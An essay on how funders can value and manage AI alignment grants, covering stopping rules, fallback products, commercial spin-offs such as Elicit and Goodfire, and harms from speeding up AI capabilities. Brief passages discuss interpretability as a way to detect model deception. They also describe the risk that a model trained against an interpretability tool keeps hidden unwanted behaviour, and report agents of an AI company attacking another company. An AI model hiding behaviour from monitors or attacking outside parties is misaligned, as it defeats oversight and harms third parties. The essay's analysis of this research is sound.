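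Goldstein and Kearney conclude that active management can reduce risk across a portfolio and, combined with a willingness to take risks at the start, make public research funding more productive. The data support the first claim better than the second. The cut projects may have produced less because they were weaker, in which case staff chose well, or because the cut disrupted them. Early outputs also don't measure research quality, since a theorem that matters in ten years may look unimportant when the grant ends.

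Patenting rates and success rates can diverge. According to Physics Today's *ARPA-E can't reach the promised land alone*, startups with ARPA-E funding patented at twice the rate of other startups after their award, but the two groups' success rates did not differ significantly. An ARPA-E spokesperson objected that the comparison left out startups that grew from university research the agency had sponsored.

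ARPA-E therefore shows that a public funder can exercise an abandonment option, which Adner and Levinthal might have doubted, but not that the agency got better research by doing so.

### Sunk costs and limits set in advance

By the time of the review, the 4 units spent on stage 1 are a *sunk cost*, money that can't be recovered. People often let sunk costs influence their decisions anyway.

Barry Staw's 1976 experiment, which McGrath and colleagues cite, is unusually similar to a grant decision. Business students played an executive allocating research money between two company divisions. Some chose which division to fund in the first round, while others were told that someone else had chosen. When the funded division then did badly, the students who had chosen it gave it more in the second round than those who had not. This is good evidence that responsibility for a choice can bias the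 next one, although the students were spending imaginary money and had no reputation among real grantees to protect.

McGrath and colleagues also summarize research on what helps organizations end failing projects. Their list, from a study by Ramiro Montealegre and Mark Keil, includes public spending limits, minimum targets, regular evaluation, visible costs, having different people start and evaluate a project, and making failure less threatening to those involved. These conditions are only associated with stopping, so the list doesn't show how much each one would help a grantmaker.

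Montealegre and Keil studied the troubled baggage system at Denver's airport. Those in charge had to recognize the problem, re-examine the plan, look for alternatives and then carry out an exit. Only one of these steps involved comparing the project's value with earlier expectations. A funder that calculates a project's value well could still fail to stop it because the funder has not worked out what to tell the team or what will happen to the staff.

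Limits set in advance can also stop a project too soon. Chip Heath's 1995 experiments found that people with a fixed budget tended to stop when it ran out, sometimes even when the next payment would have been worthwhile. Reaching a spending limit should therefore prompt a decision about whether to continue.

Continuing after heavy spending can also be the right decision. *Real Options and Resource Reallocation Processes* (Adner, 2007) describes a process of "rational escalation" in the presence of sunk costs, and simple arithmetic can justify something similar. Suppose the funder has spent 8 of the 10 units for stage 2 when it learns that the verifier has only a 5% chance of success. Finishing costs another 2 and gives a 5% chance of raising the total from 6 to 100, which is worth 4.7. The funder should therefore finish, even though it would have been wrong to start stage 2 for 10 with the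 same information.

If 2 isn't enough, a team may keep asking for more. Four requests for 2 add up to 8, even though each looks reasonable by itself. The funder should estimate the remaining cost from how earlier requests turned out. If similar teams have needed three times what they asked for, the true cost is about 6, which is more than the chance is worth.

### A procedure for alignment grants

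The following procedure combines these findings. Nobody appears to have tested it on alignment grants. The amount of paperwork should depend on the size of the grant.

Before the grant starts, the funder and the applicant write a *pre-grant record* of the agenda's main aim, the products that should survive if the agenda fails, who would use each one, and what that use would be worth. They include probabilities where the calculation needs them. Both sides date the record, and nobody edits it afterward. If a target changes, they add a new line with the date, the reason and the name of the person who approved the change. This takes almost no effort, and with such a record readers could have answered the question that ARPA-E's database leaves open.

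The record also contains a *stopping rule*, the condition under which funding will end. A rule such as "insufficient progress" is too vague to be useful. For the power-grid grant, the rule might be that the funder won't pay for stage 2 unless the world model reproduces at least eight of ten past blackouts that the team has not seen, and reviewers put the verifier's chance of success above 10.6%. The blackout test is hard to dispute but covers only the world model, so the rule also uses the reviewers' estimate for the verifier, even though that estimate depends on judgment.

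Funding should end unless somebody decides to renew it. This gives the grant the expiry date that Adner and Levinthal found missing from research projects. The person who wants to continue then has to make the case, which is fairer than asking a skeptic to prove that the verifier can never work.

The National Academies argue against a rigid rule. If ARPA-E had to end every project with two red quarters in a row, it might lose a good one because its lead researcher had been ill. The funder can allow one short extension for causes unrelated to the research, with the reason given in writing. Nearly passing the blackout test would not qualify, because if near misses are worth funding, the funder should have set the bar at seven blackouts.

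A reviewer who did not choose the grant should decide whether the project has met the rule. Staw's experiment supports this, but there is some evidence against it from ARPA-E. About 70% of its projects changed program director at least once, usually because the previous director's term had ended. If weak projects survived mainly because directors were attached to their own choices, new directors should have ended more of them. Goldstein and Kearney's 2016 analysis found no significant relationship between a change of director and early termination. With only 25 terminations, the analysis could easily have missed a real effect, and a new director still inherits the same team and colleagues. An outside reviewer is cheap enough to be worth trying anyway, especially for funders who already share evaluators and could check each other's grants.

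At the end of the grant, the reviewer lists the products that the record predicted separately from those it did not. A completed record for the power-grid grant might look like this, with invented results:

| Entry | Written before the grant | Added at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Main aim | Safety guarantee, 10% chance | Not achieved |
| Stopping rule | World model passes blackout test; verifier's chance above 10.6% | Test passed; verifier's chance 5%; funding ended |
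| Predicted product | Simulator used by 4 groups for 18 months, worth 6 | Used by 2 groups, worth 3 |
| Unpredicted product | None | Cleaned-up blackout records, worth 2 |

The simulator's value here depends on the world model working. The grant failed at its main aim and delivered half of the predicted fallback value. It also produced something useful that nobody expected. Reporting only that it produced 5 of the 6 expected units would hide both the failure and the shortfall in fallback value.

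If the team wants to continue with a new aim, it submits a new application. Suppose it proposes to check railway signals with the half-built verifier. The funder compares this with other proposals, perhaps including some from people who have worked on railway signals for years. The team may well win, because it already has much of the software and so needs less money. But the simulator gets no credit in the new application, because it already exists.

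A good team could break up during the months that a new application takes, and its discovery could then go unused, as Adner and Levinthal warned. A bridging payment, such as two months' salaries agreed at the start, would reduce this risk, but it should be too small to keep the old project going under another name. Strict rules could also make researchers propose less risky projects, and the funder has to weigh that against the money saved.

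### Counting products that nobody predicted

The blackout records are kept separate from the simulator because nobody predicted them. People find unpredicted products by searching for them after a project has failed, and a long enough search nearly always finds something. The separation may still seem unfair, since the records are just as useful to their users whether or not anyone predicted them.

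Suppose a worthless prototype has ten conceivable uses, and a quick assessment has a 10% chance of wrongly judging each one promising. If the team names one use in advance, the prototype has a 10% chance of looking valuable. If the team can check all ten afterward, that chance rises to 65% (1 − 0.9¹⁰), assuming the errors are independent. A product the team didn't predict therefore needs stronger evidence of its value, preferably that people already use it. The reviewer should also apply the same tests as for any other component, including whether the product would have appeared without the grant.

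Products that pass these tests should inform the funder's *base rates*, the average results of similar past grants. Suppose a funder reviews 20 finished grants. The grant records listed predicted fallback products worth 60 units in total, but those products turned out to be worth 18. The grants also produced unpredicted products worth 24 units.

Added together, the results come to 42 out of 60, and the funder might conclude that its predictions are about 70% accurate. In fact, the predicted products delivered only 30% of their promised value, and the average grant produced another 1.2 units that nobody foresaw. The difference matters for the next decision:

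| Fallback value in the next application | Using the combined 70% | Using separate entries |
|---|---|---|
| 6 units | 4.2 | 1.8 + 1.2 = 3.0 |
| 1 unit | 0.7 | 0.3 + 1.2 = 1.5 |

Combining the two kinds of product overvalues applicants who promise a lot and undervalues those who promise little. Unpredicted products don't depend on how much the applicant promised, so the funder should add them as an average instead of using them to inflate the promises. (A funder who cuts predictions to 30% in this way should not also apply the correction for optimistic estimates, since both deal with the same error.)

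Like other ordinary by-products, these surprises cancel out if the next-best grant would produce as many. The base rate is useful when some kinds of grants produce more by-product value than others. If past tool-building grants left 2 units on average and pure theory grants left 0.4, that would be a reason to credit a tool-building grant with 1.6 units more than a theory grant. Twenty grants are too few to establish such a difference with much confidence, and one unusually valuable product could account for most of it.

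None of this changes the forecast's score. If the record gave the simulator a 70% chance of reaching four groups and it reached two, the forecast missed, regardless of the blackout records. A funder who lets those records change the score will keep trusting adoption estimates that are too high. But one miss doesn't show that the decision was bad, because 70% forecasts should miss three times in ten.

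### Google DeepMind and sparse autoencoders

In 2025, a Google DeepMind research team pulled back from sparse autoencoders. This was the team's own decision, not a funder's, but the team changed course in public, so we can compare what it hoped for with what it later claimed.

Google DeepMind's interpretability team hoped that the features sparse autoencoders find inside a model would help with safety work, for example by revealing deception that didn't show in the model's answers. In 2024, the team released Gemma Scope, a free collection of more than 400 sparse autoencoders for Google's Gemma 2 models. The team does not seem to have published in advance a result that would make it stop, although a pre-grant record would have required one.

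The team later tested sparse autoencoders on a practical task, detecting harmful intent in users' prompts, including prompts unlike those in the training data. A linear probe, a much simpler classifier that works directly on the model's internal activity, did better. The team published this result in March 2025 and added that sparse autoencoders could still help researchers explore a model and form hypotheses.

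This is close to what the procedure requires. The team compared the technique with the next-best alternative and did not present the remaining uses as proof that the original plan had worked. The evidence justified moving people to other projects but did not show that the technique is useless, because a sparse autoencoder might find something that nobody thought to label, whereas a probe needs labeled examples of its target. The failure remains impossible to prove, as Adner and Levinthal would predict, but the team needed only to judge that its time was worth more elsewhere.

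Gemma Scope is a harder case. It was a finished product that outsiders could download, which suggests fallback value, but many of its likely users were studying sparse autoencoders, and a negative result about the technique gives them a reason to study something else. Its fallback value therefore depends partly on the success of the agenda it is supposed to outlast. A pre-grant record should list who would use the product *if the agenda failed*, which for Gemma Scope would have been a smaller group. Google DeepMind released a second collection for newer models in December 2025, so it evidently still saw some use for them, although a release is not evidence of adoption.

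Later in 2025, the team set out a broader change, which it called pragmatic interpretability. It moved away from trying to reverse-engineer neural networks in near-complete detail. Instead, it would use whatever methods helped with concrete safety problems and measure its progress on "proxy tasks", simpler tasks that stand in for the real problem.

That is a new aim, and in a grant it would need a new application. Disappointing progress toward the old aim is a good reason to leave it, but is little evidence of whether the new one will do better. "Useful for safety" is also a much easier standard to meet than reverse-engineering a network, because almost any finding about a model helps with something. The proxy tasks could guard against this if the team picks them before starting each piece of work and keeps the simple baselines. Tasks picked afterward would protect no better than the search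 through ten uses of a worthless prototype. If some of the earlier work on sparse autoencoders now proves useful on a proxy task, that belongs with the unpredicted products.

### Changes to Safeguarded AI

The Safeguarded AI program seeks the same kind of guarantee as the power-grid agenda, with AI systems producing the proofs. The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public body, set aside £59 million for the program. ARIA divided the work into mathematical tools for writing models and specifications, machine learning to use them, and applications in areas such as infrastructure.

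ARIA planned the machine-learning part in two phases. It would first pay several teams small amounts to develop proposals, then give one organization £18 million to carry out the work. It later dropped the second phase and put more emphasis on the mathematical tools, mainly because general-purpose AI models were improving quickly enough at mathematics and programming to make a dedicated effort less necessary.

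By the two-stage formula, this was a sensible use of an abandonment option. ARIA had paid for a small first phase and learned something relevant while it still held the money for the larger one. Its reason was also that AI companies may build the component anyway, not that the work had failed. Using their models need not undermine the guarantee, because a sound proof checker can verify a proof even if the system that wrote it is untrusted. However, the specification and the world model are as uncertain as before.

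A reviewer would still want to know whether ARIA had said beforehand what level of progress in commercial models would make the second phase unnecessary. AI was already improving quickly when the program began, so such progress was foreseeable. Without such a statement, a reviewer would struggle to tell whether ARIA had planned the exit or found a good explanation for it later.

The greater emphasis on mathematical tools needs a separate justification. If ARIA still values them as parts of a safety guarantee, it should re-estimate the whole agenda's chance of success with commercial models in place of the component it dropped. If it now values them mainly for checking ordinary software, that is a fallback use, and the program would have to compete with other ways of making software reliable, a field with many established researchers and tools.

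## Fallback products that can be sold

A verifier that fails to guarantee the safety of a power grid might still be sold to ordinary software companies, and the applicant could present a sales forecast as the grant's fallback value. But sales only move money from customers to a company. A safety funder benefits from them if the product reduces the risks from AI, or if some of the money returns to fund other grants.

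### What a sale is worth to a safety funder

A funder reading such a forecast has to keep four quantities apart. The *safety benefit to users* is how much the product helps people make AI safer, in the same units as for any other component. *Private profit* is what the company's owners keep, and it adds nothing to the fallback value. *Money returned to the funder* counts in full, at one unit per $100,000. Finally, the funder has to ask *what investors would have paid for anyway*. If a company would have built the same product with investors' money, the grant gets credit only for the difference:

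fallback value = safety benefit with the grant − safety benefit without it + money returned to the funder.

Suppose the power-grid team sells its simulator to electricity companies for $5 million a year, at a profit of $1 million. Four AI safety groups also use it, and each gains 1 unit of safety benefit a year. But a grid-software company had already raised the money to build an equivalent and would have released it three months later. The grant therefore bought 4 × 0.25 = 1 unit, worth $100,000. Another team gives away a tool for reading the logs of AI agents. Two groups use it, but nobody else would have built one for another two years.

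| | Grid simulator | Free log-reading tool |
|---|---|---|
| Annual sales | $5 million | None |
| Annual profit | $1 million | None |
| Safety benefit per year | 4 units | 2 units |
| Time until a company would have built it | 3 months | 2 years |
| Money returned to the funder | None | None |
| Fallback value | 1 unit | 4 units |

A market worth $5 million a year gives the simulator strong sales, but it also attracts other companies, which shortens the simulator's lead. Forethought's *What's Important in "AI for Epistemics"?* offers guidelines for avoiding projects that commercial interests would overwhelm, in the field of AI tools that help people work out what is true. In *AI for AI for Epistemics*, Forethought also predicts that, as AI automates more research and development, anyone willing to use enough computing power will be able to build strong versions of these tools quickly.

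Money returned to the funder doesn't depend on the lead in the same way. If the funder had kept a 2% royalty on the simulator, it would receive $100,000 a year for as long as the sales lasted. Three years of royalties would be worth 3 units, three times the safety benefit. A rival would probably reduce sales, but the funder would still receive its royalty on the remaining ones.

### The case for counting commercial value

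Revenue can keep a team together after its grant ends. If sales cover the $300,000 a year needed to maintain the simulator, the funder saves 3 units a year for other grants, but only if it would otherwise have paid for the maintenance. This saving is uncertain because most new companies fail. *Discovering alignment windfalls reduces AI risk*, a 2024 post from the AI research company Elicit, suggests that perhaps 90% of startups fail completely and only 1.5% reach a solid outcome.

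A profitable product can also spread without anyone persuading companies to be responsible. The Elicit post defines an "alignment windfall" as an investment that a company expects to help with alignment and to improve its finances within 3 to 12 months. An "alignment tax" helps with alignment but costs the company money over that period. The post's first example of a windfall is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgments of its answers. It is expensive, but it makes the model more valuable as well as better behaved.

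Sales are also evidence that a product works. A customer who pays for an auditing tool every month probably finds it better than the free alternatives, which is more convincing than a letter of support. But sales show only that the tool works for the customer's purpose, which may be finding ordinary bugs.

One difficulty with the windfall argument is that the more profitable a safety technique is, the sooner companies should find it without a grant. The post responds that companies can only choose among the techniques they know about. Startups tend to look only a month or two ahead, and a company that does find a windfall has a reason to keep it secret. This is a good argument for paying researchers to discover and publish profitable safety techniques, but a weaker one for paying them to sell the results, since a grantee that becomes a company has the same reason for secrecy.

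The estimate already includes all these benefits through the number of users, the length of the lead or the money the funder saves, so adding the revenue would count them twice.

### Why sales can draw effort away from safety

*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) models a worker with several tasks, only some of which the employer can measure. One example is a proposal to pay teachers according to their students' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while critics expected them to neglect curiosity, creative thinking and communication in favor of the basic skills on the test.

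Similarly, a company selling a safety product can count its sales every week, but nobody can easily measure whether the product would catch a deceptive model five years from now.

In the simplest version of the model, a worker divides effort between a measured task and an unmeasured one. The employer pays a fixed wage plus a rate *a* for each unit of measured output. The worker is happy to do some work without a bonus and will divide it however the employer asks. But effort on the two tasks is interchangeable, so if *a* is above zero, the worker puts all the effort into the measured task because only that task earns extra. If the job is worthless without the unmeasured task, the best value of *a* is therefore zero, even if the measured task is valuable and the worker doesn't mind financial risk.

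The tasks may interact less strongly than this, or even help each other. Let *B*₁ be the benefit of a little more effort on the measured task and *B*₂ the benefit of a little more on the unmeasured one. Let *d* be the effort that the worker takes away from the unmeasured task for each extra unit put into the measured one. For a worker who is indifferent to risk, and who still does some of both tasks, Holmstrom and Milgrom's formula for the best rate reduces to

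*a* = *B*₁ − *d* × *B*₂.

With *B*₁ = 4 and *B*₂ = 6, the best rate is 4 if the tasks don't interact (*d* = 0). It falls to 1 if each unit of sales work displaces half a unit of safety work (*d* = 0.5), and rises to 7 if sales work makes safety work easier (*d* = −0.5).

Elicit in effect argues that *d* is negative. The company sells research tools to people whose reputations depend on the answers, so its windfalls post treats building a valuable product and building a truthful, transparent system as the same task. That is plausible for errors that customers notice, such as an invented citation, but less so for dangers they would never see, such as a future model that hides its aims. *d* could therefore be negative for some of a company's safety work and positive for the rest.

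The funder can't set *a*, because customers decide what they will pay for, but it can limit outside work. Holmstrom and Milgrom find that an employer should restrict other activities most tightly when the main work is hardest to measure. By that reasoning, a grant for alignment theory should restrict paid consulting more than a grant for well-specified software should.

Under the model, it is also better to give the easily measured tasks to one person and the rest to another. A research group could put its product into a company and keep its researchers on fixed salaries in a non-profit. Holmstrom and Milgrom cite some supporting evidence from electronics firms, which were more likely to employ their own sales staff where individual sales were hard to measure. Nobody seems to have tested the model on alignment groups, whose staff may care enough about safety to resist commercial pressure,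 at least for a while.

### Ought and Elicit

Elicit grew out of Ought, a non-profit that Andreas Stuhlmüller founded to study how people and machine-learning systems could reason together. Ought's researchers wanted to break hard questions into small steps that people could check, an approach called factored cognition. They hoped this would keep the combined system aligned with human interests as AI did more of the thinking.

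Ought's first grant from Open Philanthropy was $525,000, according to Open Philanthropy's *Ought — General Support (2018)* (2018). Open Philanthropy added $1 million in 2019 and $1,593,333 in 2020, bringing its total to about $3.1 million. The Survival and Flourishing Fund had given Ought nearly $800,000 by June 2022, according to an Effective Altruism Forum wiki entry by Leo and Pablo (2020). Longterm Wiki's *Ought — General Support (2018)*, a secondary database, also lists a $5 million grant in May 2022 specifically for building Elicit.

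Open Philanthropy originally made the grant to Ought for its research. It expected Ought to build prototypes and perhaps move toward applications, but the grant's investigator tied renewal to impressive research progress and considered other measures less important at that stage. After finishing a series of experiments in 2019, Ought began building Elicit, first as a tool for forecasters and later as an assistant for finding and summarizing scientific papers.

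In 2023, Ought's board sold its intellectual property to Elicit, a new public benefit corporation, which is a company with a stated public purpose alongside profit. Ought (2023) says the three board members had no conflicts of interest in Elicit and used an independent valuation. Most of the staff moved to Elicit, which raised $9 million. Ought kept shares in Elicit and expected to do very little for several years, but may resume work if Elicit returns profits.

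Elicit had more than 200,000 monthly users when it became independent. By the time it raised another $22 million at a valuation of $100 million, it reported more than 400,000. In *Radically Better Reasoning*, a 2026 interview with Stuhlmüller and his co-founder Jungwon Byun on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, the host says that Elicit works with seven of the top 20 life sciences companies. They use it to rank possible drug targets and to defend decisions about launching and pricing drugs.

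The safety benefit is much less clear. In 2023, Elicit said it hoped to help in two ways. Better reasoning tools would improve important decisions, including those about AI, and a successful product would encourage AI companies to supervise a system's reasoning steps instead of only its final answers. These are reasonable aims, but there appears to be no public estimate of how far Elicit has achieved either.

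The interview contains some weak evidence on the second. Stuhlmüller describes an informal test in which his team asked several research agents to analyze about 100 papers on the toxicity of a type of cancer drug. When the team asked how many papers they had analyzed, the general-purpose models replied that they had not analyzed all of them. Elicit's agent writes its plan as a short program, which the software runs on every paper. Covering every paper is useful to a toxicologist, but the evidence is one anecdote from the company selling the product.

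Stuhlmüller also says the leading models are still trained on outcomes, so the larger change Ought wanted has not happened. He thinks AI companies are moving a little in Elicit's direction, and mentions a workflow feature from Anthropic. If Elicit influenced that feature, its safety benefit could be substantial. If Anthropic would have built it anyway, the feature is evidence that Elicit's lead is short. Byun says that for lighter uses Elicit is closer to "getting to parity" with other models, and that its advantage is applying the same process reliably to thousands of documents. A funder estimating Elicit's fallback value should therefore start with that advantage and ask how much of it is used for safety work.

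Elicit isn't a clear example of fallback value, because its founders regard it as a continuation of Ought's agenda. Separating the product from the research, which is Holmstrom and Milgrom's solution, was also difficult in this case because someone must stay behind to do the work that is hard to measure, and most of Ought's staff moved to Elicit.

### Goodfire

Goodfire shows how much investors will pay for interpretability, the study of what happens inside a neural network, though it started as a company and didn't grow out of a failed grant. Its founders wanted people to be able to understand and edit modern AI models.

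Goodfire was founded in June 2024 and raised its first $7 million that August, according to Longterm Wiki's *Goodfire*. Goodfire's *Announcing Our $50M Series A to Advance AI Interpretability Research* lists Anthropic among the investors in its next round and describes Ember, an interpretability platform that the company was developing with customers. In February 2026, Goodfire raised another $150 million at a $1.25 billion valuation, as it announced in *Understanding, Learning From, and Designing AI*. Work-Bench, one of the investors, expected the money to support research, the next version of the product, and partnerships in AI agents and the life sciences, according to *Goodfire Raises $150M Series B to Advance the Frontier of AI Interpretability*.

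The valuation reflects what investors expect to earn. There appears to be no independent estimate of how much Goodfire's tools have reduced the risk from any customer's model. The windfalls post sees reason for optimism because a company selling interpretability tools has an incentive to make their output truthful and useful. Customers can check the output most easily when they are fixing a visible problem.

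The company's plan to use interpretability while training models, which it calls "intentional design", is more controversial. Longterm Wiki reports a debate over whether this would weaken interpretability as an independent safety check. The concern is that a model trained to look good under a tool might keep the unwanted behavior and lose only the internal signs that the tool detects. Customers can see a better model today, but the value of a reliable check may become apparent only in a rare emergency, which is the kind of imbalance Holmstrom and Milgrom describe.

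The value of a charity's grant for interpretability software depends partly on what Goodfire would build without it. If the proposed tool would help companies debug their models, investors may well fund something similar. The charity would probably do more good by funding tests of whether such tools detect deception, including negative results that a vendor would have little reason to publish.

### Ways to recover some of the money

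A funder gets no money back from an ordinary grant, however well the product sells. It could instead make a *repayable grant*, which the recipient pays back if sales reach an agreed level. It could also ask for a *royalty* (a percentage of sales) or *equity* (a share of the company).

Suppose a funder gives $1 million, or 10 units, to a team with a 10% chance of building a successful company. If the company succeeds, it has sales of $5 million a year for five years, and then a larger company buys it for $40 million. The terms below are invented, and the figures ignore the delay before the money arrives.

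| Arrangement | Return if the company succeeds | Expected return |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary grant | None | 0 |
| Grant repayable in full after success | $1 million | 1 unit |
| Royalty of 2% of sales | $500,000 | 0.5 units |
| Equity of 5% when the business is sold | $2 million | 2 units |

Even the equity recovers only a fifth of the grant on average. This could justify a borderline grant, but the research still has to provide the other 8 units.

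In American law, a *program-related investment* is one that a private foundation makes mainly for a charitable purpose, with earning money not a significant aim. It can be a loan or an equity stake. The foundation can generally count it toward the amount tax law requires it to distribute each year. A charity that wants to support a safety company and share in its success may find this easier than negotiating an unusual grant, although it will need a lawyer for either.

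The agreement also has to specify who receives the return. Ought owns the shares in Elicit, not the funders who paid for Ought's research. The size of the stake isn't public. If it were 5%, it would have been worth $5 million on paper at the $100 million valuation, more than Open Philanthropy's three grants combined. Ought could use that money for more research, but Open Philanthropy couldn't move it to a better project.

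### The Cystic Fibrosis Foundation's royalties

The most successful precedent comes from medicine. Cystic fibrosis is an inherited disease that clogs the lungs and other organs with thick mucus. The Cystic Fibrosis Foundation, an American charity, first approached a predecessor of the drug company Vertex in 1998, according to Medical Xpress' *Foundation sells $3.3B in Vertex drug royalties* (2014). It then funded the company's research in exchange for royalties on any resulting drugs. BioCentury's *CF Foundation sells royalty rights for $3.3B* (2014) puts the foundation's total commitment since 2000 at $150 million.

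American regulators approved the first drug, Kalydeco, in 2012. Two years later, the foundation sold its royalty rights to Royalty Pharma, a company that buys such rights, for $3.3 billion in cash. The rights covered Kalydeco and several drugs still in development, with rates from single digits to somewhat above 10% of net sales, according to BioCentury's *Cystic Fibrosis Foundation, Royalty Pharma deal* (2014).

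The foundation also kept a claim to half the royalties on Vertex's annual sales of the drugs above $5.8 billion, as ChemDiv's *Royalty Pharma tops its record-setting $3.3B deal with CF Foundation* explains. At a 10% royalty, for example, annual sales of $7.8 billion would have brought the foundation $100 million. Royalty Pharma bought out this claim for $575 million, plus a possible further $75 million (Royalty Pharma, 2020).

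The two sales brought in at least $3.875 billion, about 26 times the $150 million committed to Vertex. That ratio overstates the return on the foundation's whole strategy, because the foundation had also invested in other drug projects. It is even less reliable for predicting another charity's return, since Royalty Pharma (2014) called the first sale the largest purchase of drug royalties ever completed.

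The drug was also the foundation's main aim, so the royalties came from a core payoff, not a fallback product. The foundation existed to help the patients who took the drug, so higher sales usually meant more of them were treated. An alignment funder can't assume that sales will track its goal so closely. For example, a drug company might pay Elicit a great deal for help with a pricing decision without making AI any safer.

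Even with this match, the royalties created a conflict of interest. Kalydeco cost about $300,000 a year per patient in the United States, and critics argued that a charity earning a percentage of sales had a reason to stay quiet about the price. The foundation said the proceeds would pay for new treatments, patient care and the search for a cure. Cystic Fibrosis Foundation (2014) presents the sale as successful "venture philanthropy". The money can do a lot of good even if the prospect of receiving it makes the charity less willing to criticize the company.

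A safety funder that owned part of an interpretability company would have a similar reason to overlook a flaw in the company's product, or to reject a grant application from a team building a free competitor. Selling the stake ends that incentive, but the sale price still depends on what buyers expect the company to earn. The foundation's remaining claim also gave it an interest in high sales until 2020. It would be safer to transfer the stake at the outset to a separate charity with no say in the funder's grants or public statements about the product. The funder would then give up control of the returned money, so it should count that money at full value only if the charity would spend it equally well.

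## Fallback products that speed up AI capabilities

A product that helps safety researchers may also help AI companies build more powerful systems. Those systems then arrive sooner, and everyone working on safety has less time to prepare. Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022), in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, call such side effects *capabilities externalities*. A funder should subtract the harm they do from the product's value:

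net fallback value = safety benefit − harm from faster capabilities.

### Estimating the harm

The harm depends on three numbers:

harm = *d* × (1 − *r*) × *c*.

Here *d* is how many days sooner the product would make dangerous AI systems arrive if nobody else ever came up with it, *r* is the share of that speed-up that would have happened anyway, and *c* is the harm to safety from losing one day.

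Suppose the power-grid team's world model comes with a general method for training AI systems to predict the results of their actions. Most AI companies don't care about power grids, but they could use the method to build better agents. With invented values of 1 day for *d*, 60% for *r* and 20 units for *c*, the harm is 1 × 0.4 × 20 = 8 units, or $800,000.

To estimate *d*, a funder could ask how much extra computing power would improve AI models as much as the method does. Suppose the effective computing power behind the leading models quadruples every year, which is growth of about 0.4% a day. A method worth 0.4% more computing power then brings later models forward by one day. A simulator of a regional grid would rarely contain anything so useful to AI companies, so the harm of 8, which assumes a one-day speed-up, is deliberately pessimistic. If the speed-up were an hour, the harm would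 be a third of a unit.

If AI companies would have found the method themselves before dangerous systems arrived, the arrival date would hardly change, and *r* would be close to 1. This guess has to be consistent with the estimate of the safety benefit, which assumed that another team would release an equivalent simulator 18 months later. An applicant shouldn't count the product's benefits as if nobody else would build it, then discount its harms because others would.

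The value of a lost day is the hardest of the three to estimate. Coefficient Giving made over $150 million in technical AI safety grants in 2025, or about $410,000 a day. If an average grant is at least as good as the next-best one, losing a day of that work means losing at least 4 units. Including work by other funders, governments and AI companies' safety teams would raise the figure, perhaps by a lot.

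The harm also depends on which day is lost. If everything happens a day earlier, including when governments and researchers start to pay attention, the lost day is a quiet one near the beginning. If only dangerous systems arrive sooner, the lost day comes near the end, when many more people are working on safety and have more realistic systems to study.

AI developers' own behavior is weak evidence about what they think time is worth. In September 2026, Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, called for the industry to coordinate on the pace of progress in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. The news agency ANI reported that OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, agreed. But a company gives up little by calling for a slowdown, and a leading company may benefit if its rivals slow down too. A company gives up more by pausing, so a pause is better evidence. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, the company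 paused part of its training for two weeks that summer, but this followed an attack by its agents on another company, so it also had a reputation to protect. These events suggest that some developers value extra time highly, but they don't provide a figure for *c*. If companies did start waiting for safety milestones before training larger models, *d* would fall, because a slightly more efficient method would no longer bring the next model forward.

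The harm is probably greatest when the agenda has failed. A working world model gives AI companies more capable agents whether or not the verifier works, but they need the verifier to prove that some of those agents are safe. The failure also suggests that safety is harder than the funder thought, which makes the time left to solve it more valuable. One exception is a component that is useless to AI companies without the missing part.

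### The power-grid grant with a harmful component

The world model has a safety benefit of 6 and a harm of 8, so its net fallback value is −2. If the verifier fails and nobody can prevent the world model's release, the funder is worse off than if the world model had never been built.

After a good review, continuing is worth −10 + 45 + 0.55 × (−2) = 33.9. After a bad review, the funder stops and gets the fallback value of −2. The grant is therefore worth −4 + 0.4 × (0.5 × 33.9 + 0.5 × (−2)) = 2.38, down from 4.86. If the team can withhold the world model, the fallback value is zero and the grant is worth 3.

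| What happens to the world model | Net fallback value | Value of the grant |
|---|---|---|
| Published if the verifier fails, no harm | 6 | 4.86 |
| Shared only with vetted safety groups | 2 | 3.62 |
| Withheld | 0 | 3 |
| Published if the verifier fails, harm of 8 | −2 | 2.38 |
| Published before stage 2, harm of 8 | −2 | 1.66 |

The second row assumes that sharing the world model with a few groups preserves half the benefit and reduces the harm to 1. The last row shows that a harmful component reverses some earlier advice. Publishing the world model before stage 2 protected its value from rivals, but here it causes the full harm whenever the world model works, including the cases where the verifier succeeds later. (The core payoff of 100 is net of any harm from releasing both parts together.)

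The right to withhold is worth 0.62 units ($62,000) before the grant starts and 2 units once the project has stopped with a working world model. It isn't enough to make a weak grant worth funding. In the borderline version, where stage 1 costs 8 units, the grant is worth −1 unit with the right to withhold and −1.62 units without it.

A harmful component also makes stage 2 look slightly better. The verifier's chance of success now must exceed only 10/102, or 9.8%, instead of 10.6%, because success would replace a loss of 2 with a gain of 100. A team could exploit this by warning that its half-finished work will be dangerous unless the funder pays for the rest. If the funder can insist on withholding the work, the threshold is 10% and the warning no longer gives the funder a reason to pay.

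### When withholding is realistic

Code, data and trained models are fairly easy to keep private. Ideas are harder, because researchers take them to their next job, and just learning that a method works can lead others to look for it. A promise to withhold is therefore more credible from a team of three with an unpublished dataset than from a large collaboration with a new training method, though unfortunately the training method is more likely to speed up AI.

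Researchers also need publications to get jobs, and some universities restrict secret research. A funder who wants the right to withhold results should put it in the grant agreement, choose who will decide, and offer a substitute for publication, such as a confidential review that future employers can ask about. Raising the subject after the team has a result it is proud of would be unfair and probably too late.

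Withholding the world model can also turn out worse than publishing it. If the model leaks to an AI company while the safety groups still have no access, the funder suffers the harm of 8 and gets none of the benefit. Publishing causes a net loss of 2, so withholding is better only if the chance of such a leak is below 25%.

*Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (Christiano, 2023) calls it unrealistic to hope that a technique will go unused because nobody has thought of it. That is a good argument against relying on permanent secrecy. A delay is more achievable, and it could be enough if the missing safety component is likely to exist in two years.

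Secrecy has drawbacks even when it works. Other teams may spend money repeating the work, and outsiders can't check a claim that the result was too dangerous to publish. An independent reviewer should see the result before the funder accepts that claim. The pre-grant record should also include the team's expected publication plan, because an applicant who promises to withhold the world model can't claim 6 units for the groups that would have used it.

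### The case for avoiding general capabilities

Hendrycks and Mazeika want safety researchers to avoid advancing general capabilities where they can. Greater intelligence can make an AI system safer by reducing accidents, but it also makes the system more dangerous if someone misuses it or loses control of it. A method that improves a safety score by making the model smarter therefore has an unclear effect on overall risk, whereas one that improves the score without making the model smarter is more clearly good.

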